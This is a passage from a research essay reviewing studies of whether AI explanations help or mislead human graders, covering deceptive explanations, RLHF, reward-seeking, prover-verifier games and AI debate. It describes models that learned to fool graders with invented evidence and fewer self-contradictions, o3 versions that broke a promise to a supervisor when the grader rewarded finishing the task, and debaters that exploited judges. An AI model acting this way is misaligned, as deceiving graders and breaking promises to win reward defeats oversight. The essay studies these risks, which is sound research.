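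Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and some readers noticed. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictory explanations belonged to particular questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference. Even so, a reader can sometimes catch a false explanation without knowing the subject, though most readers here accepted an answer that the explanation disproved.

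### Explanations written to deceive

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied 1,192 people. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could change their rating. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

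A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one.

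People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, meaning that its conclusion wouldn't follow even if everything it stated were true. For example, the fact that the broadcaster Newsmax had hired Donald Trump's former campaign manager doesn't show that it planned to expand. For true headlines, validity made no reliable difference.

Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so this comparison is between different headlines, some of which may have been easier to believe. But if the effect is real, people can notice when a conclusion doesn't follow, though that wouldn't protect them from a valid argument with a false premise.

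One of Danry and colleagues' example trivia items seems to have its labels reversed. They list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treat an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results above are for news headlines, so this item doesn't affect them.

### Worked answers to exam problems

A worked solution to a physics problem gives readers more to check than a sentence about a headline. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) had high school graduates judge answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects, but most could not solve problems at this level. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct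 judgment.

Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with R1's reasoning trace, which is the text the model generated on the way to its answer.
- The answer with a summary of that trace.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against it.

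They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. Half the answers were wrong, so a group's accuracy is the average of its hit rate H and the share of wrong answers it rejected, 1 − F. The false acceptance rate is therefore

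F = 1 − (2 × accuracy − H).

With the reasoning trace, for example, accuracy was 60.4% and the hit rate 76.0%, so F = 1 − (1.208 − 0.760) = 0.552.

| What participants saw | H | F | Sensitivity d' | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
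| Two-sided explanation | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues also list false acceptance rates directly. These differ from the calculated rates by at most 1.2 percentage points, and using them would change each sensitivity by at most 0.07.

The reasoning trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as the two-sided explanation did. The main difference was that leniency rose with the trace but not with the two-sided explanation. Even the one-sided explanation was associated with higher sensitivity than the answer alone.

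All of these differences are uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgments of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones. The gap in sensitivity between the trace and the answer alone is 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.26 even if every judgment were independent, so it could be chance. The five-point rise in false acceptances with one-sided explanations could also be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether explanations helped or merely persuaded.

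Palod and colleagues also say that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was highest when people saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces and 43.9% for one-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answer didn't know enough to judge it. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave people some useful information.

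The participants most like graders of superhuman explanations were those who said they could not solve a problem. They correctly judged 46.7% of answers when they saw the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with a two-sided one and 58.9% with the trace. These subgroups are smaller still, but I see no sign that explanations made these participants less accurate.

### Assistants that are always wrong

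Graders can often question an AI system as well as read its explanation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an assistant. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

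In the second experiment, 128 students never learned which answers were correct, and the fifth conversation was about a question they felt unsure about. The assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of them, compared with 90% for the one that had been right four times.

The third experiment, with 420 students, made it harder for the assistant to persuade them. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint that gave its answer without reasons. Half the students were shown the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

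| Assistant's record so far | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, no feedback | Conversation, with feedback | Hint, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 19% | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 16% | 21% | 6% |

Students learned to distrust the assistant that was always wrong only when they got feedback. Without feedback, they trusted it at least as much as the assistant that was always right, though the 10-point gap between the two assistants in conversations could be due to chance. Graders of superhuman explanations rarely get quick feedback, so their situation is more like that of the students who got none.

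These results show that a conversation can lead people to abandon correct answers. Testing whether it also helps them tell right from wrong requires comparing true and false arguments. Jones and colleagues did this for the first four conversations without feedback, counting only questions on which the student and the assistant disagreed. A bare hint changed students' minds 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. A conversation did so 81% of the time when the assistant was right and 48% when it was wrong. Conversations therefore led students to accept more wrong answers but many more correct ones, and sensitivity was about −0.2 with hints and 0.9 with conversations.

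This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. An assistant that was right in one of these conversations was right in all four, so its record may have helped it even though nobody confirmed its answers. In the first conversations, before it had a record, the success rates were 65% and 59%. Jones and colleagues also pooled trials from all four experiments, using only those trials where the assistant's record could not distort the comparison. In these, language models won 81% of disagreements when they were right and 71% when they were wrong, a sensitivity of about 0.3.

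The advantage of true arguments also depended on how confident people were. When people were 90% confident in their original answer, a true argument was about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade them than a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. Similarly, Nahon and colleagues found that reading ease was related to truth only when readers already had relevant beliefs. This evidence suggests that a grader with no firm opinion, as is usual with a superhuman explanation, would get almost no better at telling right answers from wrong ones by hearing the assistant argue its case.

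Palod and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since explanations seemed to help people who couldn't solve the problems. One possible reason is that DeepSeek R1 was meant to find the right answer, so its mistakes may have shown in its reasoning. By contrast, Jones and colleagues told their assistants to argue for false answers as persuasively as possible.

The model may also have argued better for true positions because, as Jones and colleagues point out, those were the answers it would have given if asked neutrally. It abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations, but a true one only once in 1,467. A model that would itself have given the wrong answer might defend it more effectively.

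### Persuasive text or trust in the machine

People may accept a wrong answer because the explanation persuades them or because they assume the model is more likely to be right than they are. These causes are hard to separate, since a fluent explanation can also make the model seem more competent.

Testing how far a bare answer moves people helps separate the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the combined effect of verdict and explanation, for both true and false headlines. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, most of the effect came from the conversation. Without feedback, hints changed the minds of 16% to 19% of students, and conversations changed 38% to 48%. The difference may come from how sure people were to begin with. Someone with no opinion about a headline may accept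 a bare verdict, while someone who is 95% sure of an answer probably needs an argument.

The conversations contained more than arguments, though. Assistants could respond to objections, and they often flattered the student. Flattery was associated with success even after Jones and colleagues accounted for several other tactics.

Other evidence suggests that explanations persuade people partly through their content. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, wrong verdicts given without an explanation had more influence on people who trusted AI more, but trust made no reliable difference to how much influence a deceptive explanation added. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated the reliability of the assistant that was always wrong at an average of 2.5 out of 7 after learning of its errors. It still won 61% of the final disagreements, which were on questions where the students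 were unsure.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, without telling participants which they were talking to. GPT-5 persuaded participants in 83% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 65%. About half of those who talked to a human thought it was an AI, but this belief made no reliable difference to whether they were persuaded. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, while the humans did so in 13%.

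In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 proposals for an innovation challenge. Some got no AI advice, some got recommendations from an AI system, and some got recommendations from the same system with written reasons. People followed the recommendations more often when they came with reasons, but they didn't make better decisions than people who got recommendations alone. The reasons may also have led them to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

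*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that screeners followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones on subjective criteria. On objective criteria, there was no significant difference. The pattern was similar for experts and non-experts. Explanations may therefore have the most influence when graders have no facts to check them against.

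*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 post on Okoone's company blog, seems to describe a later version of the study. It reports that explanations suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation, and led screeners to reject more proposals that a panel of four experts wanted to advance. It also reports that adding explanations cancelled the benefit of AI advice, but Lane and colleagues state that people given advice, with or without explanations, did better than people given none. The finding about overrides is therefore less certain than the finding that explanations increased compliance. The experts' opinions are also a weaker standard than a known answer, since nobody yet knew which proposals would succeed.

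Studies of other tasks had similar results. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that narrative explanations increased reliance on AI even when the AI was wrong, without making decisions more accurate. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of doctors and laypeople looking at images of skin, in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

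None of these experiments isolated fluency by giving people the same argument in smooth and clumsy wording. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser, but the researchers also changed the scoring method between rounds. Danry and colleagues checked that their honest and deceptive explanations were similar in length and reading level, so simpler prose is unlikely to explain the greater effect of the deceptive ones.

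### How right and wrong explanations felt to readers

None of these experiments measured whether people thought an answer was obvious or that they could have predicted it. The closest measures are ratings of how good or helpful an explanation was.

Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether each response offered good justification for its answer. Responses with explanations but no sources received nearly the same average rating when the answer was correct (5.52) as when it was wrong (5.51). Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% for correct answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones.

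Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They reported acceptance and accuracy separately for explanations that participants found helpful and unhelpful. Readers can use these figures to calculate how often participants found an explanation helpful when the answer was right and when it was wrong.

| Type of explanation | Felt helpful when the answer was right | Felt helpful when the answer was wrong |
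|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% |
| Two-sided explanation | 76% | 69% |
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% |

One-sided explanations felt helpful about equally often for right and wrong answers, so the feeling was almost useless as evidence of correctness. For reasoning traces, it may have been weak evidence. Answers whose traces felt helpful were correct 55% of the time, compared with 50% for all answers, but this difference could be chance. People still gave the feeling far more weight than it deserved, accepting 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and only 36% of the others.

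However, the direction of causation is uncertain because participants rated the explanation after judging the answer. Someone who had decided that an answer was right may have rated its explanation helpful for that reason.

The contrast between one-sided explanations and traces fits the objection to Townsend's experiment that honest mistakes may come with worse explanations than errors defended on purpose. Kim and colleagues also had ChatGPT defend a given answer, by asking it why that answer was correct. A grader should therefore give less weight to how appealing an explanation is if the model wrote it after settling on the answer.

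The answers in these experiments were also all within the reach of experts. The headlines, trivia and exam problems had known answers, and a panel of experts set the standard for the innovation proposals. The exam problems were too hard for many of the people judging them, but a good physics teacher could have found the mistakes.

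## Whether training on human approval makes wrong explanations more convincing

In the earlier Bayes example, an explanation that felt obvious had a 70% chance of being correct. That chance depends on how the model writes, and training on human approval changes how it writes.

In RLHF, asking people to judge every output would cost too much, so developers usually train a separate reward model to predict their judgments. They then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. Neither step requires anyone to know whether an output is correct. If graders approve of explanations that feel right, the reward model will score them highly. Training will then favour anything that produces that feeling, whether it is a sound argument or an invented quotation.

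Wrong explanations have more to gain from this, because graders already accept most of the correct ones. Suppose that half of the model's answers are still correct after training, but the share of wrong explanations that feel obvious rises from 30% to 60%, and the share of correct ones from 70% to 75%. Then

P(correct | obvious) = (0.75 × 0.50) / (0.75 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.50) ≈ 0.56.

Felt obviousness now distinguishes correct explanations from wrong ones only slightly better than a coin toss. For a grader who accepts whatever feels obvious, sensitivity falls from 1.05 to 0.42, while the share of explanations accepted rises from 50% to 67.5%. Approval would have risen by the same amount if correct and wrong explanations had each felt as obvious as before and the model had become correct 94% of the time. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which of these happened.

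The second outcome is possible because correct explanations feel obvious more often than wrong ones, so a model can also earn approval by being right. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the model can find the right answer. If it can't, it can raise its score only by writing more persuasively.

### The first direct test

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested the argument with human graders on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Graders judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

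The 35 graders of the reading task had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The ten graders of the programming task, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. They trained one on people's judgments of similar answers, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the graders, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

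Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but graders approved of their outputs more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Graders' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

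The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last. Graders in the first row ended up wrong more than half the time.

The table also shows roughly which answers gained the extra approval. Accepting one more answer always raises approval, but it adds an error if the answer is wrong and removes one if the answer is correct. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so if correctness stayed the same, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. By the same reasoning, wrong answers received about 8 of the 9.4 extra points in the second row. In the first row, graders accepted more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. Training therefore made graders more lenient and worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

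Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Graders of the reading task used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and graders of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

In the reading task, the trained model contradicted itself less when arguing for wrong answers, and it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Before training, one of its arguments started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and the grader noticed. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that some readers catch a wrong answer because its explanation contradicts itself, so training may have removed one of the few clues available to a grader who doesn't know the subject.

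Programs, by contrast, became harder to read. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so graders relied on their own tests, which many of the wrong programs passed. One program passed all four tests that a grader wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. This result suggests that training can weaken whatever sign of correctness graders use, but it is not evidence about felt obviousness, because these graders relied on tests.

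Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and false acceptance rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem.

The models were small and are long out of date. Three minutes is a short time to check an argument against a long passage, and graders with an hour might have caught more errors. But Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback developers use comes from untrained people who spend about a minute on each judgment. More time would also help less with a superhuman explanation, because the grader can't fully check it.

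### A dispute over the reward

A more serious objection concerns what the models could see during training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found two problems with the reading task:

- The reward models never saw the passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded.
- The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, that was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions.

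A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and switched to a newer model that was told to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. In another run, they kept the newer model and the new instructions but again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They take this as a sign that the original result is fragile. However, the reward would also rise while accuracy stayed near chance if the model were only becoming more persuasive.

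Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human graders, and they retrained models for only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense code. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in practice. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real graders in a hurry can't check a long text either.

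The criticism shows that the experiment poorly represents ordinary tasks, where developers would give the model the text it needs. The implications for superhuman explanations are less clear. A grader who can't check an explanation is much like a reward model that hasn't seen the passage, but a superhuman system can often find the right answer, unlike a model that has seen only the first page of a story. Neither team ran the most informative test, which would give the full passage to the model and withhold it from the reward model.

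The human results still stand. Graders who had the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. The dispute is about whether normal training would produce such models.

Some separate evidence suggests that training on human approval encourages empty persuasion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). However, counting these features of the text doesn't show how many more wrong answers people would accept.

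### Models that adapt to their grader

The models in the reading experiment learned a style that one particular reward favoured. A more capable model might adjust its output to whatever it has learned about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, which aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

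A model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its developer when the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but keeping the promise meant failing the task.

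| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

So the late version was far more sensitive to what the grader rewarded. It had broken the promise at about the same high rate before it received any documents, so the main effect came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty.

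Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users, company leaders or an invented European law. Training made much less difference when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so later versions probably hadn't simply become better at following documents.

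The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the grader was a program. Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether the model wrote more persuasive explanations for people. If the tendency does extend to human graders, a model might give sound explanations to people who check them and merely satisfying ones to people who judge by feel. We could then learn little from tests with careful graders about the explanations that other people receive.

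### Rewarding explanations that graders can check

The simplest alternative to rewarding approval is to reward correct answers, but this can make explanations harder to grade. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

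Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for solutions that are easy to check. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a larger model to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
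3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again with fresh copies of both models.

The aim is to train a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and few wrong ones, even when the wrong ones are written to fool it. Training on human approval gives no model the sneaky role of writing such solutions, so nothing forces the reward model to learn the difference between a correct solution and a convincing wrong one.

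People also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds, until these were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions and much more often correct. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model only for convincing the verifier, people's accuracy didn't change significantly. That comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws, so it is weak evidence.

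The method lowers accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% after training on correctness alone. The method also produces a model that is good at deception. In another flawed pilot study, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on.

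It may also fail when the gap in ability is very large. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth and produced poor, hard-to-follow solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues may not have found the best settings for verifiers that small. A person grading a superhuman explanation could be in a similar position to the smallest verifier.

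Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator then rewrites its solutions so that a verifier can check them, keeping the same answers. In their tests with small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%. A version of Kirchner and colleagues' method got 22.3%.

Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Their approach is also risky because the translator starts from a fixed answer. In the experiments on ready-made explanations, people found one-sided arguments for an answer about equally helpful whether the answer was right or wrong. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator nearly always kept the solver's answer. Rewriting would help graders if it made those errors easier to see, but if it only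 made the solutions read better, graders would accept more of the wrong ones.

Both methods also need problems with known answers, at least during training. In mathematics, computer-checked proofs can supply some of these answers even when no person knows them. In other fields, developers would have to train on easier problems and hope that the habit of writing checkable explanations carries over to harder ones. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on varied subjects could help, but they used only one set of problems and didn't test this.

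Another option is to collect approval later. In *RLHS* (2025), a language model stood in for human evaluators and gave feedback after seeing a simulation of what another model's advice would lead to. In a later study with people, a model trained on this feedback was more useful to them than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and they rated it higher in hindsight. Such feedback can reward advice for how it turns out instead of how it sounds. But correctly simulating the consequences of a superhuman explanation may be as hard as checking the explanation itself.

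## Whether hearing both sides helps graders

A single explanation feels obvious partly because it keeps readers from thinking of other answers. Lazarsfeld's readers could easily accept that Southerners coped better with tropical heat, but they might have hesitated if someone had also argued the opposite. A second AI system that argues for a different answer could make a grader hesitate in the same way.

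The second argument might only make a rival answer seem plausible, leaving the grader less sure but no closer to knowing which answer was right. The argument would help more if it pointed out a specific error. Few readers of the First Proof solution that misquoted Larry Guth would have thought to look up the theorem, but if an opponent had said that the theorem wasn't in Guth's paper, they could have checked.

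### One question, two advisers

In a consultancy, the judge can usually question the lone adviser before deciding. Researchers normally choose at random which answer the adviser defends, so it is wrong half the time. In a debate, the two advisers are often copies of the same model, and they respond to each other over several rounds. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate as a way to oversee AI, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

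Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, give an example about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The statement they count as true is that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The one they count as false is that the country funded exploratory research and then concluded that commercial supersonic flight wasn't viable.

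The adviser defending the ban pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and that the United States had prohibited civil supersonic flight in 1973 because of sonic booms. The other adviser argued that research had failed to produce a reliable commercial aircraft, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist in practice. In a consultancy, a judge might have heard only the second argument, which sounds sensible because governments often fund research and then abandon it. In the debate, the judge also learns about Concorde, and the second adviser has to explain it away.

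But the debate leaves the answer less clear than the labels suggest. The ban came three years before Concorde carried paying passengers, so there was hardly an existing market to constrain. The American government also did fund a supersonic airliner, until Congress ended the programme in 1971. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and acknowledge that no domain experts verified them.

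### Experiments up to 2024

In the first tests with human judges, in 2022, Parrish and others gave people debates of one or two turns about hard reading-comprehension questions. According to Carro and colleagues, the debates did not make the judges more accurate.

In a 2023 study by Michael and others, advisers read a text that the judges couldn't see, and the judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in consultancies with human advisers happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same text can show the judge that evidence.

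In 2024, Khan and others used language models as advisers, again with a hidden text. Debate helped human judges substantially, and making the debaters more persuasive, without retraining them, made judgments more accurate. A stronger lone adviser had the opposite effect. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. When an adviser is wrong half the time, accuracy can fall only if judges' acceptance of wrong answers rises more than their acceptance of correct ones.

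Judging claims about a hidden text is a poor model of grading a superhuman explanation, though. Quoting the text gives the judge facts they lacked, whereas a grader may have every line of a proof and still be unable to follow it.

Experiments with language models as judges can easily remove the hidden text, and their results are mixed. Kenton and others (2024) found that when the judge model had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Debate could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues summarise *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying answers.

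*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that stronger judge models did better in debates, while stronger debaters made no difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the stronger judges may have known more of the answers already. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%.

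Developers can also train models on the verdicts of debate judges. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that did this with AI models as the judges. In one, debate reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, accuracy on mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

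### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds and cited sources, and the judges could question them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

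A lone adviser changed many judges' answers but left their accuracy almost unchanged. Of judges who began with the right answer and heard the adviser argue against it, 51% gave it up. Of those who began with the wrong answer and heard the adviser argue for the right one, 75% changed their minds. The table below, calculated from the published results, shows how often judges agreed with advisers who were right and with advisers who were wrong. The first row counts judges whose initial answer already matched the one the adviser then defended.

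| Consultancy | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Sensitivity d' | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing the adviser | 62% | 39% | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| After hearing the adviser | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The adviser made people far more lenient but hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the first view of felt obviousness predicts. A debate judge has no single answer to accept, so leniency towards an adviser doesn't arise. For a judge who leans neither way, sensitivity is 2z(accuracy). Calculated this way, sensitivity rose from 0.67 before the debates to 1.05 after them.

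The experiment can't show whether debate helped because the advisers challenged each other or only because judges saw evidence for both answers. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy among people with mainstream views, but only 5 points higher among sceptics, a difference that could be chance.

Carro and colleagues tested people on ten subjects that most know little about, including nuclear fusion and exoplanets, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. Each person judged one question. Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% did the reverse. Among the 80 people in consultancies, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 20% switched to the right answer and 22.5% switched to the wrong one.

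Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. But the debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The gap in final accuracy was nine points, with a standard error of about eight, so it could be due to chance. The result agrees with that of Rahman and colleagues, which makes a real advantage for debate more likely. Even so, 42% of judges chose the wrong answer after a debate.

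Consultancy raised people's confidence the most, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but did not improve their accuracy. Debate raised their confidence from 58 to 68.

A debater can also win votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one side of debates about detective stories with devices such as jargon or extra length. This moved the verdicts of 369 people towards the rewritten side by about 9 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

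### When the model is usually right

Developers rarely ask graders to check a system that is wrong half the time, so Recchia and colleagues tested people with a model that was right on three out of four questions. They told the participants it was right most of the time.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then gave a final probability. Before the chat, half of them saw two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

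People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after the chat, but the model alone scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues report that participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Given their overall accuracy, they must have answered incorrectly in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. They therefore lost more correct answers by rejecting the model's answers than they gained by catching its mistakes.

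Seeing both arguments had several effects:

- **Overall accuracy:** It was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. Only the group without them did reliably worse than the model alone, but the arguments did not reliably increase the improvement from first answer to last.
- **Movement towards the model's answer:** People moved less when they saw both arguments. For someone who started at 50%, the average shift would have led to a probability of about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.
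- **Accuracy when the model was wrong:** People who saw both arguments did better on these questions. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.
- **Calibration:** People who saw both arguments gave probabilities that matched the truth less well.

The first and third results are compatible. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 16 points on those would raise overall accuracy by 4 points.

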